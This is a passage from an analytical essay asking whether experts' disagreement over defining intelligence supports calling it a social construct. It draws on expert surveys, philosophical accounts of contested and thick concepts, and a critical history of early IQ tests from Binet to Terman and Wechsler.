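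These numbers don't show how many researchers accepted the definition. The statement made 25 claims, many of them about heredity and average differences between racial groups, and nobody she invited could revise it. It allowed for the possibility of a partly genetic explanation of those racial differences, a view that mainstream scientists now consider discredited. A researcher could have accepted the definition and refused to sign because of the claims that followed. Campbell objected mostly to those later claims. He thought, for example, that the statement made no allowance for unequal educational opportunity.

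The signers also didn't keep to the definition they had signed. In a journal issue three years later, Gottfredson defined intelligence more briefly as the ability to deal with complexity. Robert Plomin, another signer, and his coauthor Stephen Petrill said they meant *g* by intelligence. John Carroll, also a signer, reviewed the definitions experts had offered over the years and found no agreement among them.

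The American Psychological Association responded to the same controversy by appointing a task force under the psychologist Ulric Neisser. Its members included Thomas Bouchard, who had signed Gottfredson's statement, and Sternberg, who had refused to. In their 1996 report, they noted that the two dozen theorists of 1986 had given two dozen somewhat different definitions. They saw no "cause for dismay" in this, because scientific research rarely starts from definitions that everyone accepts. They began with ways people differ, such as how well they understand complex ideas, learn from experience and overcome obstacles by thinking. Because the report was negotiated, it doesn't measure what share of psychologists holds a given view, but it does show that people on opposite sides of a bitter dispute could agree on what they were trying to explain.

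### Evidence since 2000

People who say that there are dozens of definitions of intelligence often have in mind Legg and Hutter's 2007 collection of some 70. Legg and Hutter gathered these from dictionaries, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers, but didn't survey how many people accept each one, so a definition that thousands accept counts the same as one that only its inventor uses. They thought the definitions had enough in common to condense into one, about achieving goals in many environments.

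Rindermann, Coyle and Becker (2013) set out to repeat the 1984 survey in *2013 survey of expert opinion on intelligence*. Respondents gave broadly similar answers and still supported the validity of intelligence tests. But only 265 of the 1,345 people invited took part, about 20 percent, so the similarity could reflect who chose to reply.

*Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) is the newest survey to ask researchers what they mean by "intelligence". It has complete responses from 303 researchers in fields including language technology, machine learning, cognitive science, linguistics and neuroscience. They agreed most on generalization, adaptability and reasoning as criteria of intelligence. Reasoning was also at the top in 1984. Nearly everyone in 1984 checked problem solving too, and its absence from the top three in 2025 may be a matter of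 wording. *Research Community Perspectives* defined problem solving as solving specific problems "in a familiar domain", and included new environments and novel tasks under adaptability. A psychologist who checked "problem-solving ability" in 1984 could have meant both. The respondents also came from different professions, so the two surveys can't show whether psychologists have changed their views.

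Experts disagree about whether to keep looking for a single definition of intelligence. Sternberg called the search futile in a 2024 article, comparing it to the quest for the Holy Grail (summarized in Progress Focused, *Why a universal definition of intelligence is impossible*, 2024). In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) blames the lack of consensus on definitions modeled on humans and proposes one that would allow fair comparisons between people and machines. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) also compare people and machines in *Defining Intelligence*, and define human intelligence as a person's maximal capacity to achieve a new goal by perceiving and thinking.

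### Five definitions compared

In the table, "yes" means that the authors mention the feature in their definition or their explanation of it, and "implied" means that the feature follows from something they mention. A dash means only that they leave it out. The last row gives the share of respondents in 1984 who checked the closest item on Snyderman and Rothman's list.

| Definition | Abstract reasoning | Learning | Adaptation | Speed | Social skill | Creativity |
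|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colvin, 1921: "the capacity to learn" | Implied | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Pintner, 1921: the ability to adapt to "relatively new situations in life" | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Implied | – |
| Thorndike, 1921: "the power of good responses from the point of view of truth or fact" | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gottfredson's statement, 1994: "a very general mental capability" | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes | – | – |
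| Gignac and Szodorai, 2024: "maximal capacity to achieve a novel goal" | – | – | Implied | – | – | – |
| Respondents to Snyderman and Rothman, 1984 | 99% | 96% | 77% | 72% | Not on the list | 60% |

No feature appears in all five definitions, but a definition can leave out a feature that most experts consider part of intelligence. When psychologists were shown a list of features, almost all of them supported abstract reasoning, which two of the five definitions omit, and three in five supported creativity, which none of the five mentions. Some of the dashes are there because an author wrote in more general terms. Gignac and Szodorai describe what a person's abilities can achieve without listing the abilities, whereas the 1994 statement lists several. The omission of social skill is harder to explain. Pintner comes closest to including it when he writes of "getting along well in all sorts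 of situations", and to test for that, a test maker would need to watch people deal with one another.

### Four types of disagreement

Experts who define intelligence differently may be using different words for the same thing, defining the concept more broadly or narrowly, relying on different theories of what causes intelligent behavior, or disagreeing about which abilities matter. A single dispute can involve more than one of these.

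Some definitions of intelligence differ mainly in wording. In 1921 Colvin discussed an older definition of intelligence as general adaptability to new problems and conditions of life. He preferred "the capacity to learn", though he granted that the two were in a sense substantially the same. He mainly wanted to put less emphasis on problems, so that the definition would include animals that learn only by trial and error. Two psychologists who used these definitions to rank a class of schoolchildren would probably produce similar rankings, even though a count of definitions would list them separately.

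Some experts define intelligence more broadly than others. Thurstone thought that intelligence, as people judge it in everyday life, included the will to put a plan into action, which he called perseverance. Most of the 1984 respondents left achievement motivation and goal-directedness off their lists. Suppose two students reason equally well, but one gives up when a problem gets hard. The persistent student is more intelligent by Thurstone's everyday standard, but most of the 1984 respondents would say she makes better use of the same intelligence. They could agree with Thurstone on every fact about the two students and still disagree about whether she is more intelligent. Much of the disagreement in the 1984 figures, for example over creativity and general knowledge, could also come from how broadly respondents defined intelligence.

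**Different theories of the cause.** Pintner traced adaptability to how easily the nervous system can be modified. Thorndike argued that the child who is best of a thousand at multiplying in her head will not also be the best at verbal puzzles, even if all thousand have had identical training. To assume that tests had measured one general power, he wrote, contradicted everything known about how the intellect is organized. Opinion had moved by 1984, when 58 percent of respondents preferred to describe test results with a general factor plus narrower abilities. Another 13 percent preferred entirely separate faculties, and 16 percent thought the data didn't favor either. (That question was about describing scores, not about what causes them.)

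Theorists can disagree in this way while sharing a rough idea of what they want to explain. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (2016), a discussion between Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, James Flynn criticizes the psychologist Arthur Jensen for rejecting the concept of intelligence on the grounds that there was no consensus on it and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn answers that psychologists have to define intelligence on two levels, because scientific theories need measured concepts that researchers can test against results such as school achievement. Rival theories will then supply rival measures, and evidence can count for or against them. Experts already find some of the evidence fairly persuasive. Cognitive Strain's *A Survey of Experts on General Intelligence, Race Differences, and IQ Testing* (2018) reprints an abstract that reports a consensus that *g* predicts important life outcomes,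 but none on whether narrower abilities or traits other than ability could predict them as well.

Some of the disagreement is about what matters. Thurstone and Colvin thought psychologists were giving speed too much weight, though neither was questioning whether some people think faster than others. Thurstone distinguished the bright mind, which is effective in the immediate present, from the profound one, which works on abstract and distant ends. He was sure that timed tests did justice to the bright mind but not to the profound one. Colvin also wanted tests that would give a slow, careful thinker a chance.

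Terman (1921) made a judgment of this kind in his part of *Intelligence and Its Measurement*, when he warned against condemning an intelligence test because its scores were only weakly related to success as a mill hand or streetcar driver. He also warned against defining intelligence as the ability to pass a particular test, so he needed some other standard, and he had decided that success in these jobs was not a good one. He may have been right, but someone who thought that driving a streetcar well took a lot of intelligence would have wanted a different test, and more testing could not have settled their disagreement.

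*Making Intelligence* attributes experts' disagreement to ethical values, meaning judgments of this fourth type. Snyderman and Rothman's data allow a limited check. More conservative respondents tended to think tests more useful and less biased, but the correlations were modest (0.31 and −0.38), and the researchers concluded that political ideology had little influence on expert opinion. However, political ideology is a poor stand-in for these values, since two people can vote the same way and disagree about whether a quick answer is worth more than a deep one.

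### What a survey can and cannot establish

A survey can show how far definitions of intelligence overlap and what share of a group accepts each part. Repeated surveys can reveal a trend if the questions and the kinds of respondents stay the same, but they rarely have. Between 1921 and 2025, researchers surveyed psychologists, school specialists, sociologists and computer scientists, using open questions, checklists and a prewritten statement to sign. Despite these differences, the experts consistently treated reasoning as important, along with some form of learning or coping with what is new.

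Agreement on a definition doesn't show that the thing defined exists. In the mid-eighteenth century, many chemists agreed that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston, which doesn't exist. Snyderman and Rothman conceded at the start of their report that "issues of fact are not settled via consensus."

The disagreement is over whether reasoning, solving problems and learning belong together as one ability or are several abilities to which psychologists have given a single name. Nobody seriously doubts that people do all three, and the 1984 respondents could have checked all three boxes in either case. Evidence has to come from what people can do, as the positive manifold does, rather than from what experts think.

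## Whether disagreement over a definition supports the label

Even if psychologists disagreed about intelligence far more than they do, the argument would still depend on line 2, that whatever has no agreed definition is a social construct. That line is false. Biologists have never agreed on what a species is. Some group organisms by whether they can interbreed, others by common ancestry, and others by their place in an ecosystem, and the resulting groups don't always match. A constructionist might reply that species are social constructs too, and some biologists do suspect that the lines between them are partly a matter of convenience. That reply is harder to make about life. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive and whether a definition of life should require metabolism, reproduction or the capacity to evolve, but bacteria were alive for more than three billion years before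 there were people to define life.

Astronomers had no official definition of "planet" until 2006. The discovery of Eris, an object beyond Neptune about the size of Pluto, forced them to decide whether to count both or neither, and the International Astronomical Union voted on a definition. It says that a planet orbits the sun, has enough mass for gravity to pull it into a nearly round shape, and has cleared the neighborhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition. If lacking an agreed definition made something a social construct, Jupiter would have been one until the vote and then stopped being one. That seems backwards, because the vote was itself a social event.

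Many social constructs have exact definitions. In England, a person legally becomes an adult at 18. The age was 21 until 1 January 1970, when a change made by Parliament took effect and everyone aged 18 to 20 became an adult. The definition was clear both before and after the change, and it depended entirely on Parliament.

Chess ratings are more precise still. Under the Elo system, a player with rating *A* who meets an opponent with rating *B* has an expected score of

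*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. After the game her rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is her actual score and *K* is a number that the chess federation chooses. If she starts 200 points ahead, *E* is about 0.76. With *K* set at 20, she gains about 5 points for a win and loses about 15 for a defeat. Nobody needs to argue about what a rating is, yet there would be no ratings without chess federations or something like them.

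The argument doesn't strictly require social constructs to lack definitions. Disagreement over a definition would still be some evidence for the label if social constructs usually lacked definitions and other things usually had them. But adulthood and chess ratings count against this weaker claim, because both are social constructs with definitions.

### Meaning the same thing by different definitions

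Line 2 may appeal to people partly because they assume that a word refers to whatever fits the definition the speaker has in mind. If that is true, psychologists who define intelligence differently are talking about different things, and they can seem to share only the word.

Kripke and Putnam rejected this assumption for words like "water" and "tiger". On their account, as summarized in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* (Evnine, 2014), people introduce such a word in connection with samples, and it then applies to anything of the same kind, even if nobody yet knows what makes it that kind. Later speakers learn the word from earlier ones and so go on referring to the same kind, whatever they believe about it.

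People may have first used the word "intelligence" for whatever enabled certain children to learn quickly and solve hard problems. If so, Colvin's "capacity to learn" and Pintner's ability to adapt to fairly new situations could be rival descriptions of one thing. Their disagreement wouldn't show that people had made it up, just as early mistakes about water don't show that people made up water.

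But the account is weaker for psychological terms than for water. Evnine points out that any set of samples belongs to many kinds at once. The original samples of water were all H₂O, and they were also all clear, thirst-quenching liquids. Ice and steam are H₂O but not liquids. Putnam imagined a distant planet whose lakes contain a liquid that looks, tastes and quenches thirst like water but isn't H₂O. He assumed that "the same liquid" meant the same chemical composition, which he could do because chemists had found a structure that the samples shared.

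Psychologists can't yet assume that pointing to examples of intelligence picks out a single underlying structure. A girl who solves a difficult puzzle shows reasoning, but also persistence, practice with puzzles and willingness to do what an adult asks. Pointing at her doesn't settle which of these "intelligence" refers to. The examples may also have more than one underlying structure, as with "jade", which turned out to refer to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite.

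It's also unclear that people mean a hidden structure when they talk about intelligence. Putnam denied that the liquid on the distant planet was water, however closely it resembled water. But if a scan showed that a brilliant physicist's brain worked quite unlike anyone else's, few people would stop calling her intelligent. They seem to use the word for what she can do. So Kripke and Putnam explain how psychologists could disagree over a definition and still be studying the same thing, but they don't show that psychologists are studying the same thing.

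### From "no precise definition" to "does not exist"

Some people instead conclude from the lack of a definition that general intelligence doesn't exist. Blair Fix does so in an essay for Capital as Power, which contrasts intelligence with Newton's precisely defined mass. As a general rule, this inference is no better than line 2. Hurricanes sank ships long before meteorologists set the threshold for one at 74 miles per hour. Conversely, the largest prime number is precisely defined but doesn't exist.

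Fix also offers his own definition, that intelligence is computation, and argues that *general* computation would have to include every problem anyone could ever pose. Whatever tasks a test contains, someone can invent another, so no measure of general intelligence can be complete. That is true, but an incomplete measure can still be useful. A 100-word vocabulary test can give a good estimate of how many words a person knows if the words are a fair sample of the dictionary. The real problem is that there is no comparable list of mental tasks to sample from. Test makers have to decide which tasks belong on such a list, and Fix is right that the results can depend on their decisions.

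Fix also offers a simulation in which 10,000 people perform up to 10,000 tasks and each person's average counts as their intelligence. When performance on each task is unrelated to performance on the others, the differences between people's averages shrink toward zero as he adds tasks, because nobody is good at everything. He admits that this is unrealistic. In a second version, he puts the tasks in a sequence and gives each one a correlation of 0.99 with the next. The differences still shrink, and he takes this to show that general intelligence is an artifact of measurement even if abilities are strongly correlated.

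However, only neighboring tasks are strongly correlated in this model. Tasks 100 places apart have a correlation of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, and for tasks 500 places apart it is below 0.01. Most pairs in a line of 10,000 are therefore practically unrelated. Suppose instead that every pair of tasks has the same correlation *r*, and that scores on each task have a standard deviation of σ. The standard deviation of people's averages over *n* tasks is then

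σ√(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

If *r* is 0.3, the spread of people's averages falls to about 0.55σ and stays there, however many tasks Fix adds. Whether the averages converge depends on how widely abilities are correlated, which the simulation assumes. Fix could still be right about a test that included cooking, juggling and small talk along with algebra, since, as he says, nobody has tried one that broad. But that would show only that people differ less on a very broad average than on a narrow one, and small differences still exist.

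Gatley (2025), in *Education without intelligence*, also wants to drop the word, at least from schools, because she thinks the concept harms pupils and society, not because she thinks intelligence doesn't exist. She used to teach in English schools that gave new pupils a general ability test, turned the results into target grades and later used similar predictions in university applications. She argues that schools could support and select pupils just as well by measuring what they can do at a particular time. Assessing her case would require evidence of how the tests affect pupils, and agreeing on a definition of intelligence would not make the tests harmless.

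### Disagreement as evidence

A defender of the label can drop line 2 and say only that disagreement makes it more likely that intelligence is a social construct. How much more likely depends on how often experts disagree about social things compared with other things. Nobody has counted, so the following figures are illustrative.

Suppose a woman is undecided about whether intelligence is constitutively social, meaning that social relations are part of what it is, and gives this a probability of 0.5. She thinks that experts would have a 0.7 chance of failing to agree on a definition if it were, and a 0.6 chance if it weren't. She puts the latter as high as 0.6 because of cases like species and life, and the former no higher than 0.7 because of cases like adulthood and chess ratings. Once she learns that the experts do disagree, Bayes's theorem gives her a new probability of

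(0.7 × 0.5) / (0.7 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.35 / 0.65 ≈ 0.54.

She has gone only from 50 percent to 54 percent, which is too small a change to argue about. The result depends on the ratio between her two estimates, 0.7 to 0.6, so estimates of 0.07 and 0.06 would have moved her by the same amount.

She can't count each of the 70 or so definitions that Legg and Hutter collected as new evidence, because their authors had often read one another and she has already taken the lack of agreement into account. If she applied the same ratio once for each definition, she would wrongly raise the odds from even to nearly 50,000 to one.

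She would learn more from how experts disagree. Two psychologists might agree about everything a class of pupils can do and still disagree about which pupils are the most intelligent. If she thought such a disagreement had a probability of 0.6 if the social hypothesis were true and 0.2 if it were false, observing one would raise her probability for the hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.75. It would also help the defender if definitions changed whenever schools changed what they rewarded. Her probability would fall if she found that the experts mostly agree once they see the same list of abilities, as they did in 1984.

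In 2023 a research team claimed to have found "sparks" of artificial general intelligence in an AI model. According to Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, people largely agreed on what the model had done but argued over whether it counted as general intelligence. Aguilera Briones then used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check, under several definitions, the claim that current AI systems are generally intelligent because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held up under a definition based on performance, but failed under one modeled on human psychological tests and another based on how efficiently a system learns new skills.

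More tests of the same systems might change some of these verdicts but would not settle which definition to use, so it is more likely that something besides ignorance keeps the dispute going. The systems' abilities are still not a matter of opinion, because how well a system performs and how efficiently it learns are separate questions, each with a factual answer.

### Essentially contested concepts

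Some disagreements may never end because of the kind of concept involved, as the British philosopher W. B. Gallie famously argued in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He observed that two people who disagree about whether a picture is painted in oils normally agree about what "painted in oils" means, but if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may well have different ideas of what art is, and each may have good reasons for preferring their own. Gallie called concepts like this essentially contested, and his examples included democracy, social justice and the Christian life.

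To explain essentially contested concepts, W. B. Gallie invented a sport similar to skittles, with no points or referees. Each team has its own style of bowling, relying mainly on speed, direction, height or spin. The champions are whichever team plays best, but no one officially judges this, so each team's supporters call their own side the champions and try to convert everyone else. They are arguing about both who plays best and what counts as playing well.

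A concept isn't essentially contested merely because people keep arguing about it, as Bowker (2026) stresses in *When I say essentially contested concept*. Gallie gave seven conditions, and intelligence meets some of them much better than others.

1. *The concept credits someone with a valued achievement.* "Intelligent" is certainly praise. But intelligence is usually thought of as a capacity, and people can have it without achieving anything.
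2. *The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.* Intelligence seems to fit, since it includes reasoning, learning and probably memory and speed. Someone who thinks these all come from a single process could still accept that they are different parts of an intelligent performance.
3. *People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders of importance.* This fits well. Thurstone valued depth where timed tests reward speed, and he was not making a mistake about the meaning of the word.
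4. *Changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways nobody can predict.* Mental arithmetic may count for less once everyone owns a calculator. On the other hand, reasoning was near the top of experts' lists in both 1984 and 2025, so the core has changed less than the edges.
5. *Each side knows that others contest its use and has some appreciation of their criteria.* Psychologists who write about definitions do. A teacher who calls a pupil intelligent may have no idea that there is a contest.
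6. *All sides trace the concept to an original exemplar whose authority they accept.* In the imaginary sport, this is an earlier team that everyone agrees showed how to play. It's hard to find an equivalent for intelligence. Early intelligence tests won't do, because many critics deny that those tests had any authority.
7. *Competition between the sides plausibly keeps up or develops what the exemplar achieved.* Without an exemplar, intelligence can't meet this. Rival theories may well lead to better tests, but Gallie distinguished that kind of competition from his own, because scientists have accepted methods for choosing between hypotheses.

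Aguilera Briones finds that intelligence has several of the properties on this list but leaves open whether the rival parties share an exemplar. Gallie added the last two conditions to separate essentially contested concepts from ones that are simply confused. He imagined a critic objecting that the fans in his example might be wrong to think the teams were playing the same game, since one team could be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight. He answered that the teams had all developed their styles from the same exemplar. If intelligence has no such exemplar, this answer doesn't apply, and psychologists may have been using one word for several things.

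Confusion over a word can be cured by using separate words for its different meanings. Psychologists have partly done this by giving working memory and processing speed their own names and scores. But new names would not settle disputes that really are of Gallie's kind. Evnine interprets these as disputes over an inheritance, and illustrates this with a *Star Trek* episode in which an accident splits Commander Riker into two men. Both have an equally good claim to his past, but only one can have his trombone. On this interpretation, left-wing and right-wing American Christians each claim to be the rightful heirs of a tradition that includes the Bible and the life of Jesus, and neither side would be content to take another name.

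Disputes over intelligence also involve something to inherit, the prestige of the word. When the psychologist Howard Gardner called musical ability one of several intelligences, he gave it a prestige that "talent" doesn't have. But a person can want that prestige for an ability without claiming to be the heir to any tradition.

Even if intelligence qualified, this would show that people's purposes and histories shape how they use the concept. That would support the claim that the *concept* is a social product, but not that the ability is one. Democracy is social because it consists of people governing themselves together, and it would still be social if everyone agreed on how to define it.

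### Thick concepts

A thick concept describes and evaluates at the same time. Calling a woman open-minded describes how she responds to new evidence and praises her for it. *Making Intelligence* applies this idea to intelligence, building on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's 2002 chapter on IQ research. If "intelligent" is partly praise, people who disagree about which abilities deserve praise will define it differently. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) write in *Unsocial Intelligence*, "We lack consensus on the definition of intelligence because of conflicting values."

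The best argument from disagreement to the label is that "intelligent" is a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and praises, so people with different values define it differently. This identifies a social cause of the disagreement, and it would also explain why cultures differ. But people can agree about a thick concept, as almost everyone agrees that torturing a child for fun is cruel. They can also disagree about a concept that isn't thick. Biologists disagree about what a species is, though calling a group a species doesn't praise it. Disagreement alone therefore can't show that values are responsible, and we have to look at what the experts disagree about. Thorndike doubted that intelligence was a single general power, which is a question about how the mind is organized, whereas Terman's dismissal of streetcar driving was a judgment about what matters.

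Psychologists can try to avoid disagreement over the definition of intelligence by replacing the everyday word with a technical one. *Making Intelligence* discusses a proposal to study *g* instead, because statistics would determine its boundaries, but argues that this covers only the most general level of ability. Below *g* are families of abilities, such as working memory, and below those are specific tasks. Researchers still disagree about how many families there are and what to call them. They have also long worried that the nature of *g* might vary with the tests used to extract it, which they have to choose.

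Anderson's argument also applies to how researchers check their tests. They often defend IQ by showing that it predicts health, school results and success at work. These outcomes are worth predicting because people care about them. A society that cared mainly about musicianship would want a test that predicted it, and might think IQ mattered little.

Values can also affect how much evidence a researcher should demand. A psychologist has reason to be more careful about trusting a low score if it could send a child to a special school than if it only added a point to a graph. *Making Intelligence* treats this as another way in which values belong in intelligence research, and they surely do. But the same is true of testing a drug for side effects, where the harm a mistake could do affects how sure the researcher ought to be but not what the drug does to the liver.

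### Value-laden concepts and facts

A concept can depend on values and still describe facts that don't. Doctors care about high blood pressure because strokes and heart attacks are bad for people, and they have to decide how much risk is too much. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the threshold from 140/90 to 130/80. This raised the share of American adults with high blood pressure from about 32 percent to 46 percent, even though their blood pressure hadn't changed. The threshold reflects a judgment about what is worth treating, but whether a patient's reading is 150 doesn't depend on her doctor's values.

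Measuring intelligence has the added problem of combining several abilities. Suppose Ana scores 9 for reasoning and 5 for speed, Ben scores 6 and 9, and Carl scores 4 and 4. If both abilities count equally, Ben beats Ana with an average of 7.5 to her 7. If reasoning counts twice as much as speed, Ana leads by about 7.7 to 7. Further testing won't settle which weighting is right, and people who value speed and people who value reasoning may never agree. But Carl comes last under every weighting that gives neither ability a negative value, and the scores themselves don't depend on the weights.

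Even if values explain why definitions of intelligence differ, there can be facts about what each person can do, and some comparisons will hold on any reasonable definition. *Making Intelligence* allows for this because it holds that once researchers have used their values to choose what to study and what standards to apply, they should judge the results only by whether the evidence supports them.

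Defenders of the label can draw on an argument made by some philosophers, notably John McDowell, that the things a thick concept covers may have nothing in common that can be described without the evaluation. Cruel acts include hitting, mocking and staying silent, and someone with no sense of what was bad about cruelty might be unable to see what these acts had in common or predict which new acts people would call cruel. If intelligence is like this, Ana's score for reasoning is still a fact, but people group reasoning and speed together only because they admire both. The analogy with blood pressure would then fail, because blood pressure is a single quantity before any doctor sets a cutoff.

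In *Street Smarts*, Curry (2021) argues that to be intelligent, in the everyday sense, is to be comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that an interpreter considers worth solving. On this view, social judgments are part of what intelligence is, and some disagreements about who is intelligent are therefore only apparent. If one interpreter cares about chess problems and another about settling family quarrels, they can call different people intelligent and both be right. Curry's case rests on how people use the word to praise, predict and explain one another, so it would stand even if psychologists agreed on a definition.

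### Which disagreements support which claims

The four kinds of disagreement that turn up among experts therefore bear on the label in different ways.

| What the experts disagree about | What it supports | How strongly |
|---|---|---|
| The best wording | Nothing | Not at all |
| How much the concept should include | People could have drawn its boundaries elsewhere | Moderately |
| What causes intelligent behavior | Nothing, since rival theories can share a subject | Not at all |
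| Which abilities matter | Values helped shape the concept and the choice of test items | Strongly, if people still disagree after agreeing on the facts |
| Which abilities matter | Being intelligent consists partly in being good at what one's society values | Weakly |

The support in the last row is weak because a list of definitions, however long, can't show that the abilities people call intelligent have nothing important in common except that people value them.

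None of these disagreements supports the claim that social conditions *cause* differences in intelligence. Bad schools could turn out to cause most of the differences between children, or few of them, whether or not psychologists agree on a definition.

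## What the history of the tests shows

Psychologists built the first intelligence tests without an agreed definition of intelligence, so they had to find other ways to decide which tasks to include, whose answers to use as the standard and how to turn a child's answers into a number. Their decisions are evidence about two of the claims people can make by calling intelligence a social construct: that people could have had a different concept of intelligence, and that IQ is a scale people adopted.

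### Binet and Simon in Paris

By 1904 France had compulsory schooling for children from six to thirteen, and some of them could not follow the lessons. That year the Minister of Public Instruction appointed a commission, which decided to teach these children separately, according to Mülberger's *Biographies of a Scientific Subject* (2020). One member, the psychologist Alfred Binet, took on the job of finding a way to identify them. In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals* (1905), Binet complained that doctors scarcely looked at the child and listened to the parents instead. He expected that parents who wanted their son in an ordinary school would claim the boy understood everything, while those who wanted free board and lodging for him in an institution might coach him to seem backward.

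Binet and the physician Théodore Simon tried out many short tasks on children and kept thirty. In the easiest, the examiner moved a lighted match and watched whether the child's eyes followed it. Harder ones included saying how a poppy and blood are alike, and telling the time on a clock whose hands had been swapped. Binet wanted to separate intelligence from schooling, so the tasks required no reading or writing. He considered judgment, or good sense, the core of intelligence and thought memory mattered much less. He classed one girl he was observing as an imbecile even though her memory was far better than his own.

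Other psychologists had made a different choice. Francis Galton, the first person to try to measure intelligence, thought it depended on sharp senses (Minton, 1998). The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell gave students tests of this sort, found that the results had almost nothing to do with their grades, and gave up. But the result counted against the tests only because psychologists already expected intelligent students to get good grades. Someone who agreed with Galton could have concluded instead that universities were bad at rewarding intelligence.

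Binet said in 1905 that he was trying to measure "the intelligence alone", but that his scale could not measure it as one measures a length, because nobody can lay one person's intellect on top of another's. The scale put children in order, and he thought an order was good enough for practical purposes. Curry (2025) therefore makes too strong a claim in *On IQ and Other Sciencey Descriptions of Minds* when he writes that Binet never considered his test a good measure of intelligence.

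In 1908 Binet and Simon arranged the tasks by age. A task belonged at age seven if about three-quarters of seven-year-olds could do it, and a nine-year-old who got no further than the age-seven tasks had a *mental age* of seven. They rejected a task if older children did no better at it than younger ones. They also wanted bright children to do better than dull children of the same age, so they needed another way to tell which children were bright, such as asking their teachers.

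Yet Binet had little faith in any one teacher's opinion. When he asked teachers how they judged a pupil's intelligence, about forty replied, and many said they looked at the face, especially the eyes. Some claimed they had never been wrong, while others admitted to being wrong one time in three. He then invited three teachers to his laboratory to question children they had never met, and their judgments hardly agreed.

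So he was checking his test against judgments that he had reason to distrust. Such a check can still be useful if the teachers make different mistakes, because a test that matches the average judgment of fifty teachers may be more accurate than any one of them. But if they all mistake obedient children for clever ones, a test that matches their judgments will repeat the error. Akbay, in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, sees this as the start of a circularity that has remained in intelligence testing ever since.

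### Terman's sample and his cut-off

Terman published the Stanford-Binet, an American version of the scale, in 1916. Following the German psychologist William Stern, he reported scores as a quotient: mental age divided by actual age, times 100. A ten-year-old with a mental age of twelve had an IQ of 120.

Terman drew on tests of about 2,300 people, more than 400 of them adults, but based the standards for children mainly on about 1,000 children. They went to schools in districts of average social standing, and according to Akbay most were white, middle-class Californians. Terman left out children born abroad. He then moved tasks from one age to another, or changed the scoring, until the typical child of each age scored close to 100. Only 19 of Binet's 54 tasks stayed at their original age level. On earlier versions of the scale, a child who remained average for their age would have had an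 IQ of at least 110 at five and no more than 90 at fourteen.

Terman had much less data on adults. He used 30 businessmen, 150 unemployed migrants, 150 young delinquents and 50 high-school students, and put the average adult's mental age at around sixteen. During the First World War, psychologists tested some 1.75 million American recruits and reported that white men had an average mental age of thirteen. Newspapers treated this as alarming. The journalist Walter Lippmann replied that the standards must be wrong, and he had a good point, because the average adult can't have a mental age three years below the adult average. The recruits were not a perfect cross-section of the population, but they were a much better guide to the average than Terman's few hundred subjects.

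Terman also had to decide where "feeble-mindedness", the term then in use for milder intellectual disability, began. An English royal commission had adopted a social definition: feeble-minded people could not compete with others on equal terms or manage their affairs with ordinary prudence. Terman thought this was vague and let too many people pass as normal. He drew the line at an IQ of 70, while granting that any line was arbitrary. Two brothers from a Portuguese family scored 77 and 78, just above it. He predicted that they would become dependable laborers whom everyone around them would consider normal, but he insisted that they were not psychologically normal.

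These classifications could do great harm. The US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilization in 1927, and Mülberger reports about 70,000 such operations in the United States on people labeled feeble-minded, with low IQ scores as a basis. Congress took almost no notice of the tests when it passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which restricted entry from southern and eastern Europe, and Mülberger corrects the popular story that testers were responsible for it.

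Terman had written that upbringing would never fully explain the difference between the average scores of Black and white Americans. But in 1951 he noted in the margin of his own copy that he was less sure of this, and in 1955 that he was even less sure, according to a memoir from the National Academy of Sciences (2024).

### The 1937 revision

Terman and his colleague Maud Merrill spent ten years on a new version of the test, which they published in 1937 in *Measuring Intelligence*. It had a larger sample and two parallel sets of questions, so that an examiner could test a child twice. Testers had no agreed definition of intelligence, and this was publicly known. TIME's *Education* (1937) reported that they defined it in many ways, usually as a capacity for abstraction or for meeting new situations.

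By this time Terman knew he was partly responsible for the bell-shaped normal curve his scores followed. In a passage Akbay quotes, he and Merrill explained that to build a scale with equal units they had to assume that intelligence was normally distributed. They could have checked that assumption only if they already had such a scale. They compared themselves to someone trying to climb a fence by pulling on his own bootstraps.

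The psychologist Quinn McNemar observed in 1942 that a different choice of questions would have given a different curve. If most questions are very hard, most people's scores bunch near zero and a few trail off above them, but if most are easy, the same people's scores bunch near the top. We therefore can't infer from the shape of the curve how intelligence is spread through a population.

Terman and Merrill also adjusted the test for sex. In 1916 girls had scored two or three points higher than boys at most ages up to thirteen. Boys did better at arithmetical reasoning and making change, and girls did better at finding rhymes and drawing designs from memory. A test with more rhyming tasks and fewer tasks about making change would therefore have increased the girls' lead. For the 1937 version, Terman and Merrill dropped some tasks they considered less "fair" to one sex.

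Equal averages on the revised test are therefore no evidence that the sexes are equally intelligent. The 1916 figures are better evidence, because the gap was small even though Terman had not yet balanced the tasks. Selecting tasks could make the averages equal only because each sex did better on some of them.

Terman treated social class differently. In 1916, children whose teachers placed them in the "superior" social class had a typical IQ about seven points above the average group's, and those in the "inferior" class about seven points below. He attributed these differences mostly to inborn ability and did not look for tasks that would remove them. Whether or not he was right about either gap, his beliefs about which groups really differed influenced which differences the test continued to show.

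### Wechsler's new kind of IQ

David Wechsler, the chief psychologist at Bellevue Hospital in New York, worked with adults, and the quotient suited them badly. People keep getting older long after their test performance stops improving, so a man of 40 with a mental age of 16 would have an IQ of 40 under the literal formula. Testers avoided this by dividing every adult's mental age by a fixed number, but they used different numbers, from 14 to 18.

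The quotient could also mislead people about children. Akbay gives Wechsler's figures for a child who is always two standard deviations below the average for his age. His IQ would rise from 76 at age six to 81 at ten and 84 at fourteen, even though his place among his peers stayed the same.

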